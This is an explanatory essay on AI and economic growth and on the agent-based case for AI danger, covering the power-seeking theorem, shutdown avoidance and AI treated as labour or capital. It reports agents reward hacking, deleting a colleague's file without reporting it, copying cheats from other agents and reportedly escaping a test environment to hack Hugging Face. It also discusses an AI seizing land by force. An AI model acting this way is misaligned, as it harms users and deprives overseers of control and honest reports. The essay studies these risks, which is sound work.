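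The Stanford lab now tracks 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because an explosion might lower it. In the formula Y = A·K, the ratio is 1/A, which falls as technology improves. The lab compares each indicator with the range expected from its behaviour up to 2019. On 1 July 2026, it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, both of which had been rising for a long time. Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

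Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity all counted as neutral. Output was growing at about its historical average, and productivity by either measure was growing at about its recent pace. Productivity is a better test of AI's effect than output, because building a data centre adds to output even if its AI is never useful.

These figures are good evidence that an explosion has not started, but they are little help in predicting whether one will. Trammell and Korinek warn that if an explosion began in automated research, there would be very little advance sign of it in economic data.

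### Powerful AI with growth of 4% to 5%

Some of the people building AI expect much faster growth soon. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites a forecast of 10% to 15% growth a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and advice from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, who are economists, believe that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

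They recommend asking how much richer a country will be before guessing its growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes 4.7% annual growth. A tenfold rise over the same period takes 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country 100 times as rich as at the start. Growth would have to rise gradually from 2%, so it would need to exceed these average rates in the later years.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they think this depends on five conditions that are unlikely to all hold. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what machines make. Buyers must exist for the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value, and it must speed up technology by automating research. If each condition had a 60% chance and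 they were independent, all five would hold only 8% of the time. That figure is too low if some conditions holding makes the others more likely to hold. For the same reason, Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections are less damaging than they look.

Moll and Imas's view is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's, because an explosion could be very unlikely by 2041 and still have even odds by 2100. Moll and Imas explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, but they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

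In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) present three scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much time it saves and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. The economists attach no probabilities to the results.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
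|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only about half the rate that counts as explosive. The modest scenario implies a larger gain than Acemoglu's estimate, and in four years instead of ten. The Stanford lab's readings for mid-2026 cannot show which scenario is closest, because almost all of the difference between the three comes after 2027.

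Faster research contributes almost nothing. In the extreme scenario, it raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce a singularity because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. It also leaves out advances in robotics. Full automation over a longer period has a large effect. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reports an earlier model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which growth reaches about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years.

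The extreme scenario also depends on how fast firms can add capital. According to the newsletter The State of AI, halving the assumed responsiveness of capital cuts the gain in GDP from 32% to 21%. Average wages then end up 9% lower than without AI, instead of 10% higher.

Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises a June 2026 paper that estimates how much growth would justify AI companies' investment. The paper finds that the spending makes sense if AI raises GDP by between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030. This suggests that the companies expect a boom, but companies have overinvested in new technologies before.

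### Whether growth explodes and whether AI is dangerous

Growth could explode without AI being dangerous, because the formula Y = A·K still applies if every machine does exactly what its owner wants. RAND, a research institute, estimated that an economy using AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to tools. Its scenario assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), so the estimate is not evidence that they will.

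AI could also be dangerous without explosive growth. Bottlenecks slow an economy because it needs many kinds of work. A new medicine, for example, needs trials, factories and doctors as well as a good design. An attack on a power grid needs only a few skills and no regulator's approval. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that people's preference for human-made goods could hold GDP down while military strength or chip production exploded.

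Slow growth is reassuring only if it happens because AI can't do much. If AI is extremely capable but growth is slow because hospitals take time to adopt it and power stations take years to build, growth figures are a poor measure of the danger. Moll and Imas expect something close to this, so their growth figure of 4% to 5% should not reassure anyone worried about what very capable AI might do.

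AI's dangers can also keep growth low. Erdil and Besiroglu note that firms may not use AI they cannot trust. If people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks for this reason, and σ were only a third, automating everything else would raise output about eightfold, which might not be enough for explosive growth if it took decades. An existential catastrophe could end growth. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios omit catastrophic risks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* contrasts this with the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company and put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. The economists' model was not built to address that risk, so its results do not conflict with his estimate.

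Trammell and Korinek note that people on both sides of the debate use AI's potential to raise growth as a rough measure of its potential to do harm. This is reasonable, since AI that could run a whole economy without people could probably do a great deal of damage. Very fast growth would also leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. But fast growth would not show whether the AI had goals that conflicted with people's, or whether people could still stop it.

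## AI as an agent: how decision theory and computer science derive danger

People who start from the agent picture usually argue from four premises:

1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Those goals will not exactly match what people want.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after a shutdown.
4. An AI much more capable than people would succeed in getting the resources and preventing the shutdown.

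If all four are true, people could lose control of AI and might never regain it. The AI would not have to be conscious or hostile.

The third premise is a form of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The Fermat team, for example, ran short of computing resources when many agents shared a machine. A system that cared only about finishing the proof would have had a reason to take over more machines, whoever owned them, and to stop anyone who tried to end the run early. A system that cared only about curing malaria could have the same reasons. Sceptics such as LeCun reply that people who fear this assume machines would be like humans, who evolved to compete for power. But the premise requires only that the AI plans well, whether or not it enjoys power.

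The second premise rests on the difficulty of putting everything people want into a reward, a problem economists know from employment contracts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject the overall argument, mention a well-known example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

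### Does consistency imply goals?

One argument for the first premise starts from consistency. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it will pay to swap tea for cocoa, cocoa for coffee and coffee for tea. It then has the same tea and three fewer pennies. A trader could repeat these swaps, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent had no money left.

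In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit the expected-utility formula if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms are about lotteries, which are options with known chances of each result:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
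- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

Coherence arguments combine this theorem with money pumps, in which an agent that violates an axiom risks losing things it values and getting nothing in return. A very advanced AI would avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility. Writers on AI safety often add that it would therefore gather resources and resist shutdown.

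The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern exploitation, and Thornley argues that an agent can safely violate completeness. For example, someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they still can't rank the two when a dollar is added to the egg, they are not indifferent, because an indifferent person would take the egg and the dollar. A trader might persuade them to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know which trades are coming, this rule never requires them to act against their preferences, and it protects them from every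 money pump of this kind.

Thornley has a good objection to the claim that advanced AI must, as a matter of mathematics, maximise expected utility, but it is not very reassuring about whether AI would seek resources. A person who cannot rank the egg against the album would probably still like both, and so would want the means to get them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to a later step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can assign the highest utility to whatever the agent does. By this standard, a robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximiser, although nobody would say it has a goal.

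*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked: an agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes loses by being inconsistent, so whatever corrects its inconsistencies will tend to make it pursue those outcomes more steadily.

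A better reason to expect AI with goals is that customers pay for results, so developers train systems to achieve them. This argument supports the first premise without any axioms, but it makes the premise a prediction about what people will choose to build.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle whether the third premise follows from mathematics or only from treating machines like people. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, and its next state depends only on its current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

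Suppose a robot starts in a corridor. It can let people switch it off, after which it stays off forever, or it can go into room A. From room A it can move to room B, and it can stay in either room indefinitely. The rewards for being off, being in room A and being in room B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The table shows where two robots end up under each of the six orders. The far-sighted robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, while the short-sighted one considers only the reward from its next step.

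| Reward for Off | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Far-sighted robot | Short-sighted robot's first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A | Room A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B | Off |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B | Room A |

The far-sighted robot avoids shutdown in four cases out of six, because two of its three possible futures are in the rooms. If room A led to eight more rooms instead of one, the robot would avoid shutdown 90% of the time. The short-sighted robot avoids it only half the time, however many rooms there are, because it compares only Off and room A.

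Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem applies when the long-run outcomes one action can lead to include a copy of those another can lead to, as the two rooms include a copy of the single Off state, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. For any reward function, if its rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them do not resemble the game's own score.

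They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot change. The average is over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off. In room A its power is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

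The best policy does not always seek power in this sense. In another of their examples, one route can eventually lead to any of three end states, while a second can lead to only two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, because the second route reaches its two end states sooner. Turner repeated this example in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

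The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent weights the distant future about as much as the present. Turner and colleagues caution that agents often have incomplete information in real tasks and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but state that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

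The "most" in the theorem gives every reassignment of the rewards equal weight, but developers do not choose rewards at random. If they give Off the highest reward, as in the first two rows of the table, the robot accepts shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking.

The model also contains no people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they do not yet know when seeking power would mean taking it from someone else. The theorem supports only the third of the four premises, and only for an ideal planner with a more or less arbitrary goal.

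### From ideal planners to trained networks

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but a network need not end up pursuing reward itself. A child whose parents praise tidiness may grow up to like tidy rooms, or may tidy up only when the parents are watching. Either way, the child need not spend adult life seeking praise. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a forum post, argues similarly that trained systems need not have fixed final goals or maximise expected utility. A network might instead have many habits triggered by different situations.

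This objection weakens the link between the theorem and real systems, but habits can be dangerous too. Longer and less familiar tasks tend to favour planning, because a habit that worked in training may fail when circumstances change. Turner and colleagues point out that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, try to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones.

For agents that are not ideal planners, they also offer a measure of power that counts only what an agent knows how to do. Anyone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. By this measure, an AI can gain power just by learning, without acquiring new resources.

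### Services instead of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned the first premise in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a chip. A service would have a fixed budget and finish when it delivered its product. Some services could do the research that improves others. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but none would need a long-range goal.

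The Fermat team comes fairly close to this, since it had one product to deliver, but it planned and divided the work itself. A customer who wants a whole project done will often prefer a team like this to ordering hundreds of small services and combining the results. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to be constantly tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, although they think the resulting loss of control will discourage people from going too far.

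Drexler's proposal shows that superhuman ability does not logically require one agent with a lasting goal. It is less convincing as a forecast, because companies are already selling agents. A limited task also does not ensure that an AI will use limited means. A service with internet access may find ways to complete its task that nobody intended.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they don't think greater power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, follows from greater capability. Modern humans have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. They therefore think the useful comparison is between AI and people using AI, rather than people without it.

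Writers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on limiting its power, by having organisations monitor AI systems, install circuit breakers that halt them when they cross a safety threshold, and give each system only the access it needs. They expect market forces to drive most of this work, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

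Western University's *We the Doomers* suggests that computer scientists mostly ask how an agent can achieve its goals, and pay less attention to who sets them. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but they put institutions first, so their view is closer to the economic picture than the agent picture.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that badly behaved systems would fail before anyone trusted them with important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave without being stopped would not be caught this way. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and they expect developers to have the advantage because they can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to look for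 deception.

Much depends on whether people with AI tools can keep up with AI working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can't keep up in chess, where a human partner can do little better than accept the computer's moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. The Fermat proof looks like an exception, since the agents needed so little human help. But it also illustrates the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because Lean checked every step regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

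*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with earlier technologies and so merely a new tool. The objection seems logically right, because a technology can spread slowly and still pursue goals. But slow adoption would give people more time to find and correct failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where the safeguards they usually rely on, markets and ordinary regulation, are weakest.

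Catastrophic misalignment means a catastrophe caused by AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions. They call it a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. A speculative risk can still deserve a lot of attention, since the measurements might have shown that the asteroid would hit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe their view and the fear of superintelligence as rival worldviews, each of which may seem obviously true to those who hold it. They warn against changing sides because of a single disappointing product.

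### How current agents behave when they can cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of reward hacking by 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

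Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. Cheating therefore does not simply increase with ability, and developers can probably reduce it a good deal, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The high rates are harder to reconcile with their story about the paperclip robot, because companies released the models that had them to the public. A model with a low rate may have learned to do the work honestly, or it may have learned which shortcuts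 testers notice.

The UK government's AI Security Institute defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an out-of-scope or forbidden action, and cautions that the label does not necessarily imply intent to deceive. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks such as exploiting security flaws. All five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

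In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) found that whether agents cheat depends a great deal on what other agents have done. One might expect little such dependence if cheating came from a stable goal. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models. In the first round, when agents had no record of their teammates' work and knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

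Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when its label showed that it had been rejected. This looks more like imitation than planning, because an agent that wanted only to pass the test might copy a cheat that had worked but would have less reason to copy one that had failed. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

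Some cases outside such experiments look more like instrumental convergence. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to someone else's computers as a means to an end, as the third premise predicts. The goal of a good score on one test was enough to lead to this, without any long-range goal.

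METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. Many failures seem more mundane. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43% of the reports, reward hacking for 6% and self-modification for 0.7%. In the collection, 3.4% of the incidents are rated severe. Neither source can show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

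This is fairly strong evidence for the second premise, since agents often pursue something other than what their users wanted. It is much weaker evidence that agents have goals that outlast a task. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives this view some support. According to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But misbehaviour can spread from one kind of task to another without any plan behind it.

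The theorem about shutdown applies to agents that care about the distant future. An agent that cares only about its current task is more like the short-sighted robot in the corridor. It could still do serious damage in a few hours, but it would have no reason to spend months quietly gathering resources.

Better evidence of a long-range goal would be an agent that pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at them. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a later paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors, may help in looking for this. It proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that fails differently each time is probably just unreliable, but it would be much more worrying if all its failures served the same end.

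## Whether AI counts as capital, labour or a new population

Economists call people's work "labour" and the things people own "capital", and an AI that pursues goals fits neither category very well. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economics courses teach ideas that are useful for most purposes but misleading about AGI. He says the words "labour" and "capital" come with assumptions that AGI would break. In his view, students also learn to expect markets to reach equilibrium, to treat GDP growth as a measure of how much the world is changing, and to think about trade but not about killing people and taking their property.

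Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, software, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as starting companies, doing research and learning new skills. He acknowledges that the language models of 2025 could not do this.

### What the word "capital" implies

Most economic models count AGI as capital because it isn't human. Byrnes thinks the word "capital" also suggests something that people have to find a use for. Economists tend to assume that people would have to do a lot of research and development to fit AI to each new job. Byrnes expects one AGI design to be able to learn many jobs, as humans do. He points out that 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to take up industrial design can just learn it.

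People who call AI capital can still be worried about it, though. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also treats AI as capital, and concludes that it will become an increasingly general substitute for labour, so owners will have less need to pay people. Maxwell Tabarrok is much more optimistic in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He argues that machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, yet labour still receives about half of all income. The two essays disagree about whether some work will always be left for people, and classifying AI as capital doesn't answer that question.

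One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that AI is closest to human capital, the economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive. This describes what AI does more accurately than comparing it to an oven. But a surgeon's skill takes years to acquire and is lost when the surgeon dies, whereas a company can copy an AI's skill onto every suitable computer it owns.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen writes that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in total factor productivity, but that none of these defines it well. He doesn't think of AI as just another machine, so that can't be why he expects it to change the economy slowly. One of his reasons is that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that adding intelligence does not raise productivity dramatically.

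### When workers multiply and when machines do

Byrnes's central example compares two patterns that economists know well. Wages may fall at first when a human population grows, but they recover as people find new productive things to do. When demand for a product grows, its price may rise at first, but manufacturers expand and learn to make it more cheaply, so the price ends up lower.

Suppose a country's workforce doubles overnight. If capital receives a third of income, a common textbook formula for output is Y = K^(1/3)·N^(2/3), where K is machines and N is workers. With the same machines shared among twice as many workers, wages fall by about 21% and the return on machines rises by about 59%. The higher return encourages people to build more machines, and once the number of machines has doubled too, wages are back at their original level.

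Now suppose solar panels become 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles. After ten doublings, a $100 panel costs about $11.

AGI would be a worker that factories can make. Suppose an hour of its work is worth $30 to a firm and costs 10 cents to provide, though Byrnes guesses the cost would be lower. The population pattern suggests that the price will stay near $30, because AGIs will keep finding useful things to do. The equipment pattern suggests that it will fall towards 10 cents, because firms will keep making AGIs as long as they are profitable. In his earlier post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes argues that the price depends on whether new uses or new AGIs appear faster. Either way, somebody can make a large profit by expanding, so he expects the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year.

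The textbook formula gives a more definite answer if AGIs are perfect substitutes for human workers and an economy can build both AGIs and ordinary machines. Let q be the cost of making one AGI worker, and let N count human and AGI workers together. Investors will divide their money so that both investments earn the same return. Ignoring wear and tear, that happens when K = q·N/2, which gives

wage = (2/3)·(q/2)^(1/3)

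return on investment = (1/3)·(2/q)^(2/3)

If the cost of an AGI worker falls to an eighth, the return on investment quadruples and wages halve, because each worker ends up with an eighth as many machines. If that cost then stays the same, wages stop falling even as the number of AGIs grows, because the number of machines grows with it. AGIs would therefore be like a growing population in that there would always be work for them, but their pay would depend on the cost of making them, as it does for equipment. People competing with them would have to accept the same pay. Restrepo reaches a similar result in a more detailed model, where wages approach the value of the computing power that could do the same work.

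A human population behaves differently because nobody manufactures people when wages are high. The population pattern is also fairly recent, since economies have centred on capital and labour for only about two centuries, according to the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In farming societies, a larger population usually meant less land per person and lower wages. If AGIs faced a similar limit, such as a shortage of energy or metals, wages would fall further than the formula suggests. Byrnes doubts that any shortage would last long, because brains show that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a computer as capable as a person.

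Cowen distrusts the comparison. According to *Dare I call this the Lump of Intelligence fallacy*, he said that explaining growth by population relies too much on a single factor, since populations have often grown without more innovation or productivity. This is a good reason to doubt that more AGIs would automatically bring better technology. It is a weaker objection to the calculation above, where total output grows because workers and machines both multiply, and the only new technology is a cheaper way to make AGIs.

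### Can the market for AGI reach equilibrium?

Byrnes concludes that AGI has no equilibrium price. A reader objected that a market is in equilibrium whenever buyers and sellers agree on a price, even if the price will change tomorrow, and that economists often study equilibria that change over time. The textbook formula supports this objection, because wages and returns in it hold steady while the numbers of machines and AGIs grow without limit.

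In the discussion of his earlier post, Byrnes explained that he used "equilibrium" to mean a process that comes to rest. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until new factories opened, and then the price would settle. With AGI, he expects supply and demand to keep increasing each other until solar cells and factories cover the Earth.

Byrnes and his critics are therefore using one word for two things. He still fairly criticises anyone who analyses AGI by shifting one curve in one market and holding the rest of the economy fixed. Introductory courses teach that method because it works for goods like socks, but AGIs could found companies that buy more AGI.

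### GDP and the missing customers

GDP could be a poor guide to AGI's importance. Byrnes gives the example of a technology that transforms daily life but adds little to GDP because it is so cheap, while regulation keeps the rest of the economy expensive. A reader replied that GDP misses some things, such as unpaid housework, but that AGI would raise GDP noticeably by transforming many industries. Both points seem right.

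Another reader asked who would buy what AGIs produced. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an imaginary economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines' owners want 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, or 200 items in total. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of the machines stand idle.

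Byrnes thinks AIs could be customers. They may not want films or fast cars, but they could want to cure cancer or build quantum computers. People already spend money on such projects. Jeff Bezos, for example, puts about $2 billion a year from his Amazon fortune into rockets.

The reader answered that it matters whose wishes the spending serves. If an AI buys steel because its owner wants a hotel, the owner is the customer and the AI is only a purchasing agent. An AI would count as a consumer only if its spending preferences were independent of its owner's.

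Byrnes dismissed this as accounting. GDP counts final purchases, such as a family's bread, but not intermediate goods, such as the bakery's flour. Where slavery was legal, he supposed, food for enslaved workers would have counted as an intermediate good, like fuel for a tractor. Under a different legal arrangement, the same food would have counted as final consumption, and GDP would have risen without anyone eating more.

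He is right that such labels don't change how many factories exist. GDP counts new factories as investment, so machines that built more machines would raise it even if nobody consumed anything extra. But somebody has to want those factories. If AIs only carry out their owners' wishes, growth depends on how much the owners want, and it could continue for a long time if the owners want rockets or just more wealth. Imas and the economist Phil Trammell discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why demand is unlikely to collapse, and what would happen if some people or AIs valued wealth for its own sake.

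If AIs spend money on aims their owners never chose, demand won't necessarily run out, but people will have lost control of part of the economy. Whether an AI is a consumer depends on whether it has goals of its own and the money to pursue them, so the question leads back to the agent picture.

### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

The economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) divide the inputs differently in *Hardware and Software*. They observe that making anything takes physical action and instructions for that action. They call everything that performs the action hardware, including people's muscles, and everything that supplies the instructions software, including people's thinking. A bakery's ovens and its bakers' arms are hardware, while its recipes, its bakers' judgement and its scheduling program are software.

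The table shows their estimates of how much each input added to American growth, which averaged 2.71% a year from 1968 to 2019.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Physical labour: 0.17 points | Physical capital: 0.64 points |
| Software | Cognitive work: 1.13 points | Digital software: 0.75 points |

These figures are rough. When Growiec and colleagues accounted for changes in the tasks within jobs, the contribution of digital software rose to 1.28 points and that of physical capital fell to 0.34.

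In their basic model, people and machines can replace each other within either row, but production always needs both rows:

Y = F(physical labour + machines, cognitive work + digital software)

Growiec and colleagues use "mechanization" for replacing human muscles with machines and "automation" for replacing human thinking. Workers displaced by mechanization in the Industrial Revolution could move into jobs that required thought. Growiec and colleagues therefore call it "false comfort" to expect new jobs to appear in the same way when machines do the thinking. In their model, the usual division into capital and labour is a special case where machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. This was a reasonable approximation of an industrial economy, which helps explain why economists found the division useful for so long.

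Digital software, unlike human thinking, is nearly free to copy, so the amount in use can grow as fast as the computers that run it. With the values Growiec and colleagues chose to match American data, a thousandfold increase in hardware would raise output only about sevenfold if the amount of software stayed the same. If AI could do all the thinking, software would grow with the computers, and output would also rise a thousandfold.

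They expect economic growth eventually to match the growth of computing power, which they put at 20% to 30% a year, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. But computing grew at that pace while it was a small part of the economy, and the whole economy might not be able to grow that fast.

Growiec and colleagues' forecast depends on AI becoming able to do every essential kind of thinking. If it can't, human thinking continues to limit growth, which stays near 2% to 3% or slows. The historical data can't show whether AI will reach that point, because human thinking and digital software mostly complemented each other from 1968 to 2019. Growiec and colleagues instead base their expectation of full automation on philosophical and technical arguments and the opinions of AI experts.

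Dividing inputs this way makes it harder to forget that AI does the part of the work that only people used to do. But a model with capital and labour also produces very fast growth if capital can replace labour completely, so the new terms change the results little. They also do not give AI any goals. Growiec and colleagues say their framework is too simple to address the risk from AI that pursues the wrong aims. Growiec still takes that risk seriously, and writes in *The Hardware-Software Framework* that future growth will most likely not benefit humanity and that he is turning to the study of existential risk.

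### Trading with people or taking from them

Introductory economics shows that two parties can both gain by trading, even if one of them is better at producing everything. But this compares trade only with having no dealings, and Byrnes points out that violence is sometimes more profitable than either. Suppose people own land worth 100 to an AI. Trading with them gains it 10, while seizing the land gains it 100 minus whatever it loses in the fight. Trade is then better only if the AI would lose more than 90 by fighting. An AI far more capable than people might lose little.

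Property rights could prevent such a seizure only if somebody enforces them. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* argues that property rights depend on a commitment to punish criminals even when punishment costs society more than the crime did. Growth models assume this enforcement, so they leave out whether it would continue, which is what people who worry about AGI most want to know.

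A reader defended economists, saying they ignore AI coups because they don't expect AI to be able or inclined to launch one, not because the word "capital" has misled them. Byrnes replied that he doesn't mind economists who think AGI would be drastic but don't expect it soon. He objects to those who have never considered it and reason that AGI must be impossible because economies don't behave that way.

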